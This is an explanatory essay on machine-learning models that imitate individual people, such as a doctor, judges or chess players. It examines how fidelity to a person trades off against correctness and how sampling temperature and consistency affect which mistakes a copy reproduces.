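# Imitating one person, mistakes included: fidelity and correctness in models of individuals

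## What it means to copy one person, and why mistakes come along

In machine learning, copying an individual means training a model to act as that person would, including in situations the person has never met. Suppose a clinic trains such a model on ten years of one family doctor's diagnoses, with each patient's file (age, symptoms, test results) paired with the diagnosis she wrote down. A new patient, a man of 61, has a hot, swollen joint at the base of the big toe and a normal level of uric acid in his blood. He has gout, a disease in which crystals of a uric acid salt form in the joints, and a needle sample from the toe would show the crystals. But the doctor learned as a student that a normal blood level rules out gout. She still follows this rule, which is wrong because the level can be normal during an attack. She would almost certainly tell the man that he has a skin infection, and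 a good copy of her will usually tell him the same.

The doctor is invented, but models of this kind exist. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, modelled 31 individual doctors who grade photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. Other researchers have modelled individual chess players, video-game athletes and writers. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) describes how people might use such models. A chess player could rehearse against a copy of next week's opponent, a tutoring company could use a copy to fill in for a popular tutor who is ill, and a busy person could have a copy of themselves answer email. In each case the copy is valuable because it resembles a particular person. *Mimetic Models* also warns that the copy may reproduce that person's biases, or even amplify them.

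### The basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It can describe a person as well as a model. For patients with files like that of the man with the swollen toe, the doctor's policy might be to diagnose a skin infection nine times in ten and gout once in ten, when she gives more weight to the look of the toe than to the blood test. The *demonstrator* is the person whose recorded behaviour a model learns to imitate.

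*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest way to imitate a demonstrator. The model receives a situation and predicts the demonstrator's next action, and training adjusts it until its predictions match the recorded actions. Training uses no measure of whether an action was good. Bratko (1997), in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, credits the phrase to the computer scientist Donald Michie. Some of the early clones flew a simulated aircraft. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, explain that each of three pilots got a separate autopilot because people fly the same flight plan in different ways. One pilot may hold a steady altitude with the throttle, another with small movements of the elevators, the flaps that pitch the nose up or down.

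Training a separate model for each person takes a lot of data per person, which few doctors can supply. A *demonstrator-conditioned model* avoids this problem by learning from many people at once. Its input includes an indication of whom to imitate, which can be a name, a learned vector (a list of numbers that represents the person), or a record of that person's past behaviour. The network that Guan and colleagues built does much the same job differently. It processes the photograph in layers shared across all 31 doctors, then uses a separate output layer for each doctor to predict that doctor's probable grade. What the network learns about retinas from one doctor's grades therefore helps it predict the other doctors' grades.

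Any such copy can be judged in two ways. *Fidelity* is how closely the model's behaviour matches the person's. *Correctness* is how good the behaviour is by a standard independent of the person, such as the crystals in the joint or the best move on the board. That standard is sometimes hard to obtain. For their eye photographs, Guan and colleagues had three retinal specialists discuss each disputed image until they agreed, and treated the agreed answer as correct.

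Most work on imitation treats fidelity as a means to correctness. An engineer who wants a robot to stack boxes records a skilled worker because the worker stacks boxes well, and would rather leave out the worker's bad habits. The aim of copying an individual is resemblance. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) draws this contrast for chess, where programs have played far better than any human for years, but a model that predicts one amateur's next move, blunder or not, is harder to build.

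### Why the training objective keeps mistakes

Behaviour cloning usually minimises a quantity called the *cross-entropy loss*. For every case in the record, the model assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis. The loss for that case is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the diagnosis the doctor actually made, so the loss is small when the model put high probability on her answer and large when it put high probability elsewhere. Write *p* for the doctor's policy in a situation *s* and *q* for the model's. The average loss over many such cases is then

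$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p(\cdot\mid s)}\left[-\log q(a\mid s)\right] \;=\; H\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\big) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

The first term on the right, the entropy, measures how unpredictable the doctor is, and training cannot change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from hers. It is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal, so the loss is lowest only at *q* = *p*.

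Here are three models of the doctor facing patients like the man with gout, whom she calls infected nine times in ten:

| Model | Skin infection | Gout (correct) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the doctor | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Exaggerates her usual answer | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Usually right | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.70 |

The model that would serve the patient best has the worst score, with about eight times the loss of the exact copy. The formula has no term for the state of the patient's joint. The model learns about the disease only from what the doctor wrote, and for this kind of patient she mostly wrote the wrong thing. If she had been right nine times in ten, a model that is right nine times in ten would have scored best.

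Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, states the result for behaviour cloning in general, assuming unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent the demonstrator's policy, and exact optimisation. Even then, the clone recovers the demonstrator's actual policy only if the record includes everything she acts on.

The model assigns a probability to each possible diagnosis, and a setting called *sampling temperature* affects how it chooses one. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out, at temperature *T* the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1 this changes nothing, so the exact copy would output "gout" for about ten of every hundred patients like ours. At 0.5 it would do so for about one. As the temperature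 approaches 0, the model gives the doctor's usual answer every time and drops her rare ones, whether right or wrong.

This matters for how researchers score fidelity. Suppose they count how often the copy and the doctor give the same diagnosis. On these patients, a copy at temperature 1 agrees with her 82 per cent of the time, because both of them vary and their rare answers seldom coincide. A copy that always says "skin infection" agrees with her 90 per cent of the time. The second copy scores higher even though it never gives the right diagnosis, which she sometimes does. Comparing the distribution of each copy's answers with hers would favour the first copy.

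### Slips, settled errors and disagreements

A reviewer would also query entries in the doctor's files other than the gout cases. One evening, running an hour late, the doctor saw a patient with a swollen toe and a high uric acid level, thought "gout", and clicked on "goitre" a few lines up in the menu. If she were given the same file the next morning, she would enter it correctly. This is a *slip*, a random mistake that the same person would often not repeat in the same situation.

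Her diagnosis of the man with normal uric acid is a *settled error*, a mistake that a person reliably makes in a given kind of situation because of a false belief, a bias or a missing skill. If she sees his file again in a month, she will very probably give the same diagnosis for the same reason.

The doctor recorded a woman with a blood pressure of 134 over 84 as having hypertension. A colleague would not have done so, because the two doctors follow different guidelines. Leading American guidelines set the threshold at 130 over 80, and European ones set it at 140 over 90. No further test on this patient would settle the matter, since both doctors accept the reading and differ about where the threshold should be. This is a *disagreement*, a difference between people where neither is mistaken, or where no agreed standard settles who is.

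The psychologist James Reason drew an older and slightly different distinction between kinds of error, which *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* summarises. In slips and lapses, someone has an adequate plan but fails to carry it out or remember it. In mistakes, the plan itself is wrong, often because of missing knowledge or a misconception. Reason's distinction also separates the goitre entry from the gout belief. But for a model that learns from frequencies, what matters is whether an error recurs. If a doctor is unsure about a faint shadow on an X-ray, and calls it pneumonia on Monday and nothing on Tuesday, one of those answers is a slip in the sense used here, even though she wrote what she meant to. A doctor who always reads the wrong column of a particular laboratory form has a settled error, even though her medical reasoning is sound.

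A single entry in the record rarely shows whether the doctor made a slip, followed a wrong habit, or followed a habit that is merely her own. Distinguishing a slip from a habit requires repeated cases, and judging whether the habit is wrong requires a standard independent of the doctor.

### The argument that fidelity must give way

With these terms, the worry about copying people fits into five steps:

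1. A successful imitator reproduces the person's distribution of actions.
2. That distribution contains mistakes.
3. So the imitator makes those mistakes.
4. Mistakes are unwanted.
5. So fidelity must sometimes give way to correctness.

The first step is close to true by definition, if success means the lowest possible cross-entropy, but real imitators may not succeed. The doctor may have seen only three cases of a rare disease, which is too few to learn her policy from. She may also rely on things that are not in the file. Suppose she diagnoses a chest infection whenever a patient looks grey and walks in slowly. Among patients whose files look identical, she might diagnose infection in half. A model that sees only the files will also diagnose it in half, but at random and often in the wrong patients, so its diagnoses will be erratic even though hers are consistent. Tasks with many steps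 add another difficulty, which *Physical AI* (2026) describes for robots. A small error, such as a misaligned grasp, leads to a situation that no demonstration covered, where the model has nothing to imitate. The person would not have made these errors, so they cannot be defended as faithful copying.

Few would deny the second step, since everyone makes mistakes, but there is dispute over how many. If the clinic counts every departure from the majority of its doctors as an error, the blood pressure diagnosis counts as one, just as the gout diagnosis does. Correcting both would make the copy right about gout, but it would no longer resemble this doctor on blood pressure, where her view was as defensible as anyone's.

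The inference to the third step holds for distributions but is weaker for single cases. If the doctor picks the wrong menu entry once in five hundred files, an exact copy at temperature 1 will do so about as often, but on different patients. A copy may not make the mistake at all at a low temperature, or if training smooths over such rare events. Researchers disagree about how much this can improve on the original. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) gives the usual view, that a cloned policy can at best perform as well as its demonstrator. Guan and colleagues hold that a network can do better than its teacher provided the teacher's errors are random, and the builders of the early clones used the term "clean-up effect" for a clone surpassing its original. Neither idea is likely to help the man with gout much, because his doctor's errors are not random.

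The fourth step, that mistakes are unwanted, depends on who is using the copy. The patient wants the right diagnosis, but a medical school training students to catch a colleague's errors needs a copy that makes those errors.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that even perfect imitation of imperfect demonstrations can fall short of the policy the expert intended. The doctor wants to diagnose gout correctly. If she saw the crystals from the man's toe, she would presumably drop her rule about uric acid, so a copy that diagnosed him correctly would be faithful to her intention, though not to what she does. If she saw the European guideline on blood pressure, she may well keep her threshold. In that case, a copy that changed it would not be faithful to her intention either.

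## Random slips and settled errors: what a model of one judge keeps

In the 1960s psychologists began testing the third step of this argument, that a copy makes the original's mistakes. They gave an expert a batch of cases, each described by a few numbers. As the copy, they used a very simple formula, fitted to predict the expert's judgments from those numbers. Then they compared both with the true answers. The formula was usually slightly more accurate than the expert, even though they had not used the true answers to fit it.

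### A formula in place of the judge

This method is usually called *judgmental bootstrapping*. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, credits the term "bootstrapping" to the psychologist Robyn Dawes. The term suggests that forecasters can lift themselves by their own bootstraps. Statisticians use the same word for a different method. In this literature, a "judge" is anyone who makes judgments, such as a doctor or a loan officer.

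Suppose the clinic gives the family doctor 200 files, each with the patient's age, temperature, uric acid level and number of swollen joints. She rates from 0 to 10 how likely each patient is to have gout. A linear regression finds a weight for each of the four numbers so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to her ratings. Uric acid gets a large weight because she relies on it. The clinic can put a new patient's numbers into the formula to estimate the rating she would give.

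This is a simple form of behaviour cloning, since the fit uses only the files and her responses. But the formula gives a single rating rather than a probability for each possible rating. It therefore always gives identical files the same rating, while the doctor might rate the same file 6 on Monday and 4 on a busy Friday.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) pointed out that replacing a judge with such a formula affects accuracy in two opposite ways. The formula doesn't make the judge's random slips, which should help. But it also drops anything useful the judge does that a weighted sum cannot express, such as noticing that two results matter only in combination. An equation shows which effect is larger.

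### The lens model equation

The equation comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik's "lens model", in which a judge sees the outcome only through a set of cues, such as test results. It breaks down a judge's accuracy as follows:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

All five quantities are correlations, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no linear relation.

- *r_a* is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes.
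- *R_e* is how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes. It depends on the task and not on the judge.
- *R_s* is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge. Researchers often call it consistency.
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of those two weighted sums. It is high when the judge's weights do much the same work as the right ones.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge picks up something true that a weighted sum misses.

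The equation follows from using regression to split the judgments into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder, and splitting the outcomes the same way. In least-squares regression, neither remainder correlates with any weighted sum of the cues. The correlation between judgments and outcomes can therefore come only from the correlation between the two weighted sums, which gives the first product, and the correlation between the two remainders, which gives the second.

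Now replace the judge with the formula. A weighted sum predicts the formula perfectly, so *R_s* becomes 1 and the second product disappears. The accuracy of the model is

$$r_m = G\,R_e,$$

and its advantage over the judge is

$$r_m - r_a = G\,R_e\,(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

The first part is the gain from perfect consistency, and the second is the loss of any valid knowledge that the weighted sum doesn't capture. *G* is the same for the judge and the model. If the judge gives a useless cue a large weight, the model does too.

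### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

Goldberg tested this on a hard diagnostic task. For each of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, 29 clinical psychologists saw 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated on an 11-step scale how psychotic the patient seemed. Other clinicians had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Psychologists of the time believed that the pattern among the scores mattered more than any single score, which should have put a weighted sum at a disadvantage.

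Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings. He also averaged the 29 ratings for each patient to make a "composite judge", and fitted a formula to that.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Match of weights, *G* | .68 | .72 |
| Predictability of the diagnosis, *R_e* | .46 | .46 |
| Consistency, *R_s* | .77 | .89 |
| Match of remainders, *C* | .08 | .13 |
| Accuracy of the judgments, *r_a* | .28 | .35 |
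| Accuracy of the model, *r_m* | .31 | .33 |

For the typical psychologist, the first product in the equation is .68 × .46 × .77, or .24. The second is .08 × .89 × .64, or about .05. They add up to .29, close to the .28 that Goldberg measured (averages over 29 people do not multiply exactly). The model's accuracy is .68 × .46, or .31. The model gained about .07 by being perfectly consistent and lost about .05 by leaving out what the weighted sum could not express.

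The model was more accurate than the person it imitated for 86 per cent of the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted the models on only a tenth of the patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest, the figure was still 72 per cent.

These gains were small compared with the error that remained. Removing the typical psychologist's inconsistency raised accuracy from .28 to .31. A weighted sum with the best weights would have reached .46, and the remaining gap of .15 was due to the psychologist's weights. The least accurate psychologist scored .14, and the model of that psychologist scored .16.

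Averaging the psychologists' ratings helped more than modelling the psychologists one by one, as the table shows. When 29 people rate the same patient, their random deviations largely cancel, so consistency rises from .77 to .89. Their mistakes in weighting also partly cancel, because one psychologist may give a score too much weight and another too little. The cancelling of weighting mistakes is easiest to see in the models, which have no random deviations left to cancel. Averaging the predictions of all 29 models gave .33, against .31 for the typical model. The average of the ratings reached .35 because it also kept some valid judgment that no weighted sum captured.

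Even the average fell well short of .46, because averaging does not cancel mistakes that most of the psychologists share. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that a model of several judges will inherit their shared misconceptions. Averaging also does not help someone who wants a copy of one particular psychologist, although there are theorems about when a model of many imperfect people can outperform them all.

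### How much of the judge is in the formula

Dawes doubted that the formulas succeeded because of the judges at all. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test he ran with Bernard Corrigan. For each of several tasks, they built 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only the direction of each cue, so that a better test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. On Goldberg's task, the random formulas averaged .30 and the models of the psychologists scored .31. In a study where students at Illinois predicted other students' grades, the judges scored .33, their models .50, formulas with random weights .51 and formulas with equal weights .60.

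Weighted sums of the same cues tend to agree as long as the weights have the right signs. In Dawes's example, X and Y are unrelated cues, and the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at .80 even though their weights are reversed.

A model that is more accurate than its judge may therefore contain little of that judge beyond the choice of cues and their directions, so its greater accuracy is not evidence of fidelity. *R_s* is better evidence because it compares the model with the judge. For the typical psychologist it is .77, which leaves a good deal of the psychologist's behaviour unexplained. Some of that behaviour consists of slips, but some may be consistent habits that a weighted sum cannot express, such as always ignoring one score when another is low. Showing judges the same cases again can separate the two. In one study that Armstrong reports, loan officers who saw ten companies a second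 time gave the same prediction about bankruptcy for 89 per cent of them.

That study also shows how much a model's accuracy depends on its form. In it, Robert Libby found that 77 per cent of the loan officers were more accurate than their models. Goldberg noticed that many of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them and refitted the models to the same judgments, 72 per cent of the models were more accurate than the officers.

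A weighted sum preserves a judge's main mistake well when that mistake is relying on a bad cue. Armstrong describes a 1917 study of experts who rated 500 ears of corn to predict the crop. A formula reproduced their ratings closely but had little correlation with the actual yield, and its weights showed that the experts overvalued ear length. In another study, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. A patient's apparent suspiciousness correlated at .49 with their predictions but at −.03 with actual assaults. A faithful formula would be, in Armstrong's phrase, "applying the wrong rules more consistently," because it would give suspiciousness a substantial weight for every patient, including those for whom a psychiatrist might have overlooked it.

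He believes this happened in a study of interviewers for the Israeli military, who rated conscripts' chances of success. The interviewers favoured independent-minded conscripts, and the researchers then checked the ratings against later desertions, imprisonments and other breaches of discipline. The interviewers scored .230 and the models of them scored .216. But the interviewers were not obviously wrong. Independence may help someone succeed as a soldier without improving their discipline, in which case the interviewers and the researchers disagreed about what success is.

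### How often the formula wins

In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and 1,110 models. On average, the models' correlation with the truth was .07 higher than the judges'. The gain was .12 for novices and .03 for experts, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for experts ran from −.07 to .10, so experts may have gained nothing. When they corrected for measurement error and other distortions in a smaller set of 44 tasks, the average gain rose to .23 and experts gained more than novices, so the effect of expertise is unsettled.

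The results also varied by task. Rounded to two decimal places, the differences that Kaufmann and Wittmann list favour the model in 35 tasks, the judge in 11 and neither in 6 (in their own summary, they count 42 in the models' favour). Models beat students at estimating runners' marathon times by .16 to .24. The models' largest losses, from .14 to .19, all came from one study in which clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from a summary of their responses to inkblots. Models also did worse than doctors deciding whether to prescribe antidepressants, polygraph examiners looking for lies, and managers predicting which insurance salesmen would succeed.

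The lens model equation allows for such losses when *C* is large, which means the judge knows something useful that the weighted sum leaves out. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, examined 259 task settings and found that judges' accuracy averaged .55 and their models' .64. The models' advantage was smaller where judges were more expert or more consistent, and where *C* was larger. *C* averaged .17 in settings with experts and .03 in settings with novices. A simplified copy of an expert can therefore lose some of the expert's skill along with the slips, and make mistakes that the expert would not.

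### Newer models of individual people

Machine learning can fit more flexible models than a weighted sum. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) modelled 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, using 22,361 bail hearings. In each hearing, the magistrate chose between releasing the defendant on a personal bond and requiring a secured bond, for which the defendant must put up money. The models were decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is over a certain age or has earlier warrants.

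For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a small tree reproduced at least 85 per cent of the decisions. This figure is inflated because Manchanda and colleagues had first removed the 18 per cent of cases that none of a magistrate's good trees could predict. The trees still captured largely personal patterns. In similar cases, magistrates matched their own earlier decisions 76 per cent of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. For defendants aged 24 or under, the models of two of the magistrates gave opposite answers in 94 per cent of cases. At least one of these magistrates may have a settled error about young defendants, or they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The study did not compare decisions with what defendants later did, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

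The removed cases show that a decision a model fails to predict is not always a slip. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 of them. Some were obvious slips, such as a form on which someone had ticked two incompatible boxes. In others, the magistrate knew about charges in another county or had heard details at the hearing that were missing from the data.

But extra information does not always improve a decision. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict the decisions of bail judges. The predicted decisions were better than the real ones, and the researchers concluded that judges treat noise as signal. A judge may depart from habit for a reason, such as a defendant's manner in court, and still make worse decisions on average.

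In the largest recent experiment, Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Improving out-of-population prediction*) asked 1,440 ordinary Americans to estimate the average high temperature in three cities for each month of the year. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city, making 4,320 models in all. Among people who had no other help, the average error was 16.1 degrees Fahrenheit, and replacing their estimates with the curves reduced it by 0.75 degrees. The improvement was largest for cities in the southern hemisphere, with no clear improvement for American cities.

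Someone who forgets that Sydney's seasons are reversed will put its hottest months in the middle of the year. If that person also types an oddly low number for June, the curve will bring June back into line with May and July, but it will still show a hot June, when Sydney is in winter. Hardy and colleagues suspected that some of their participants made this mistake. Smoothing can correct a stray estimate but not reversed seasons, which may partly explain why more than 15 degrees of average error remained.

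### What a low temperature does to mistakes

Lowering the sampling temperature also makes a copy of the family doctor more consistent than she is. The effect on her mistakes depends on which answer she gives most often.

Take two kinds of chest X-ray that she finds difficult, and suppose that she only ever gives one of two answers, pneumonia or an old scar. The first kind shows faint pneumonia, and she recognises it 60 per cent of the time. The second kind shows an old scar that resembles pneumonia, and she recognises it as a scar 40 per cent of the time. An exact copy at different temperatures would be right this often:

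| Sampling temperature | Faint pneumonia | Old scar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as the doctor) | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a sampling temperature close to zero, the copy is right about every case of faint pneumonia, where she was wrong four times in ten, and wrong about every scar, where she was right four times in ten. The low temperature has removed her slips on pneumonia and turned her tendency to misread scars into a consistent error.

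If the clinic sees equal numbers of X-rays with faint pneumonia and with scars, the copy is right half the time at every temperature. Lowering the temperature only shifts mistakes from the patients with pneumonia to those with scars. If four in five of the X-rays show faint pneumonia, the copy's accuracy rises from 56 per cent at a temperature of 1 to 80 per cent near zero. If four in five show scars, it falls from 44 per cent to 20. A low temperature therefore makes the copy more accurate when the person's most common answer is right in most of the cases that come up. Goldberg's formulas also replaced a judge's variable responses with a usual one, though it was closer to the average response than to the most common.

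The dividing line is at 50 per cent only because there are two possible answers. If the doctor were right 40 per cent of the time and split her mistakes evenly between two other diagnoses, the right answer would still be her most common one, and a copy at a low temperature would always give it. The copy would always make a mistake only if she made that same mistake more often than she gave the right answer.

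A judge's inconsistency can protect other people from a settled error. Armstrong cites experiments in which academic reviewers were biased against surprising findings, and he advises researchers with new findings to hope that the reviewing system is unreliable, because they might then eventually get published. A model that copied such a reviewer and was sampled at a low temperature would reject their papers every time.

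Inconsistent decisions can also provide the evidence needed to correct a bias. Suppose a company's recruiters nearly always reject applicants without a degree but occasionally hire one. How those few employees perform shows whether the recruiters are wrong. In the theoretical model in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019), an algorithm can remove the biases in past human decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough. Otherwise it codifies the biases or makes them worse. But the algorithm must also learn how the employees performed. A copy trained only on the recruiters' choices would learn that they occasionally accept such applicants, and at a low temperature it would stop accepting them.

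The third step of the argument, that the imitator makes the person's mistakes, therefore holds for settled errors, as long as the model's inputs and form can represent them. A weighted sum or a neural network can easily represent the doctor's rule about uric acid, and greater consistency only makes either model apply it more strictly. For slips, the step holds only if the copy samples from the doctor's full range of answers. Lowering the temperature usually avoids her slips, but the copy then also misses the cases she gets right only occasionally.

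## Personal mistakes in models of individual chess players

To test whether a model reproduces one person's habitual mistakes, a researcher needs thousands of that person's decisions and a reliable way to judge each one. The family doctor's clinic lacks both, but chess provides them. A *chess engine* is a program that looks for the best move in a position. The strongest engines, such as Stockfish, play far better than any human, so they can grade every move a person makes. The website Lichess publishes its members' games, and some members have played more than 40,000.

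The grade is usually the change in the player's chance of winning. The best move leaves that chance unchanged, and any worse move lowers it. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), an early paper on predicting human moves, counts a move as a *blunder* if it lowers the player's chance by 10 percentage points or more. In an even position, that is about as bad as losing 1.7 pawns. McIlroy-Young and colleagues put roughly 35 per cent of all moves in this class, so it covers much more than losing a queen.

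Slips, settled errors and disagreements all occur in chess. Someone who puts the queen where a pawn can take it, and sees this a second later, has made a slip. Someone who keeps trading rooks in endgames where the trade loses is making a settled error. Players who prefer different first moves usually disagree without either being mistaken, because an engine rates several first moves almost equally.

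If a player faced the same position many times, we could tell slips from habitual errors, but exact positions rarely recur after the opening. By the fifteenth move, only 0.02 per cent of the positions in McIlroy-Young and colleagues' test games had also appeared in the same player's training games. A model therefore has to learn what a player does in similar positions.

### A model for each of 400 players

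In 2022 McIlroy-Young and colleagues built models of individual players from Maia, a neural network that predicts the move a typical player of a given strength would make. Chess sites express strength as a *rating*. On Lichess, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75 per cent of the time. Maia comes in nine versions, for ratings from 1100 to 1900. The researchers *fine-tuned* the 1900 version for each of 400 amateurs, meaning they continued its training on that player's games. They were surprised that starting from a version closer to the player's own rating made little difference.

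Each model learned from 80 per cent of a player's games, and the researchers tested it on games it had not seen. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often repeat from memory. On average, the personal models predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of a player's moves than the general Maia for that rating. But this took a great many games:

| Games the person had played | General model | Personal model |
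|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The personal model trained on 1,000 games did worse than the general one. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model learns chance details of its training games and so treats some of the player's one-off mistakes as habits.

Both kinds of model predicted good moves better than bad ones, but the personal models were more accurate at every level, from the best moves to serious blunders. This suggests that their advantage did not come only from learning which of several good moves a player prefers.

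### Identifying players by their blunders

The researchers then used the models to identify who had played a set of games. They ran all 400 models on 100 games by one player and picked the model that predicted the most moves. It belonged to the right player 98.3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.25 per cent for a random guess. When they used only the player's blunders, the figure was 98.9 per cent.

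A lead of a few percentage points is enough to identify the right model because it adds up over many moves. A hundred games contain about 4,000 moves by the player. If the right model predicts 55 per cent of them and a wrong one predicts 50 per cent, they should score about 2,200 and 2,000. Chance typically shifts each score by only about 30, so even with 399 wrong models, one will rarely outscore the right one.

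McIlroy-Young and colleagues think the result suggests that mistakes are the most distinctive moves. The rise from 98.3 to 98.9 per cent is weak evidence for that, since it amounts to two or three players in 400. The more impressive finding is that identification remained almost perfect with about a third of the moves.

The models also picked up which bad moves each person chooses, which helps far more in identifying a player than how bad those moves are. For comparison, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the amount that each move lost, in hundredths of a pawn, and it named the right player at most 1.4 per cent of the time.

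Openings probably contributed. With all types of move included, accuracy in identifying players from 100 games fell to 95 per cent without the first five moves by each side, and to 55 per cent without the first fifteen. The blunder test seems to have included openings, since the researchers compare its result with the 98.3 per cent figure, which includes them. If a player always meets a certain opening with the same poor reply, a model can learn that error by memorising one position. Learning how someone goes wrong in positions they have never met is harder.

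At least some blunders are personal. If they were all random slips, equally likely for anyone of similar strength, another player's model would predict them just as well. But a personal mistake need not be one the player makes consistently. Suppose a woman falls for a certain kind of trap 15 per cent of the time, and other players of her strength do so 10 per cent of the time. Many small differences like this would identify her over 1,000 blunders.

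If mistakes help identify players, those who make few of them should be harder to tell apart. There is some sign of this among grandmasters, who hold the game's highest title. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tried to model a few and did not get the same gains in accuracy. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained separate models of ten grandmasters, and they too describe individual style as difficult to isolate at this level. Top players can all play in many styles and often choose the same very accurate moves.

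### Copies from twenty games

Few people have played enough games to train a model of the 2022 kind. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Learning to Imitate with Less* that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1 per cent of Lichess players have played that many. Newer systems need fewer games from each person because they are demonstrator-conditioned models, which learn from many players at once.

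*Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) models 47,864 players with one network. A vector of 256 numbers for each player controls how the network combines a set of shared components. From 100 games, the system identified the right player 94.4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy at predicting moves ranged from 45 to 69 per cent across players, so some are much easier to copy than others.

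Tang and colleagues' system, Maia4All, can model someone from about 20 games. It does so in two stages:

1. The researchers fine-tune a general model on players with long records, whom they call prototypes. They choose equal numbers at each level of strength, and each prototype gets a vector.
2. For a new player, a second network reads the 20 games and finds the prototypes who play most similarly. A weighted average of their vectors becomes the new player's vector, and further training on the 20 games adjusts that vector alone.

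This raised accuracy from 51.4 per cent for the general model to 53.2 per cent. The network that matches players can also identify a person directly from about 20 games. It picked the right player out of 1,100 candidates 89 per cent of the time.

A copy made from twenty games must get much of its information about the person's mistakes from other people. Twenty games contain about 800 moves, and only a few of those will be blunders of any one kind. If the prototypes similar to the new player share a weakness that the player lacks, the copy may blunder where the player would not. The gain of 1.8 points is for moves of all kinds, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

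General models have improved too. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1 per cent of moves, the best result so far on a standard test set. This figure is not comparable with Tang and colleagues' because the test sets differ. Maia-3 receives the recent positions and the players' ratings but not their identities, although its design would allow a vector for an individual in place of a rating.

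No model could come close to 100 per cent accuracy in predicting a player's moves, because the same player does not always choose the same move in the same position. The tests also exclude many slips, because Monroe and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both leave out moves played with less than 30 seconds on the clock, when play becomes more erratic.

### Why the copy blunders less than the player

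In these tests, a model predicts a real person's next move in a real game. The tests do not measure how often the model would blunder in games of its own, which depends on how the software turns the model's probabilities into a move. Frisoni and colleagues, for example, have their models play the most likely move.

Always choosing a model's most likely move removes many blunders. *Otter* (Kumar, 2026) describes a general model whose first guess matches the human move 55.2 per cent of the time, and whose five most likely moves include it 91 per cent of the time. The paper reports that the model systematically underpredicts blunders. Its first guess tends to be a sensible move even when the player blundered.

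A simple calculation shows how this can happen in a model with perfectly accurate probabilities. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) considers an idealised player who is *c* times as likely to choose any particular safe move as any particular blunder, where *c* is greater than 1. If a position has *n* legal moves and *b* of them are blunders, this player blunders with probability

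$$\frac{b}{b + c\,(n-b)}.$$

Suppose there are 30 legal moves, only one is safe, and *c* is 15. The player finds the safe move 34 per cent of the time and blunders the other 66 per cent. The blunders are spread over 29 moves, each with a probability of about 2 per cent, so the safe move is by far the most likely single move. A copy that always plays the most likely move therefore never blunders here. The same is true for this idealised player in every position that has a safe move, however often the player blunders.

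Real blunders are less evenly spread. Taking a pawn that looks free can lose the game, and a particular player may take such pawns 60 per cent of the time. A copy that always plays the player's most likely move will take them every time, just as the doctor's copy at a low temperature misread every scar. It reproduces a blunder only when that blunder is the player's most likely move, so it leaves out mistakes that the player spreads over many different moves.

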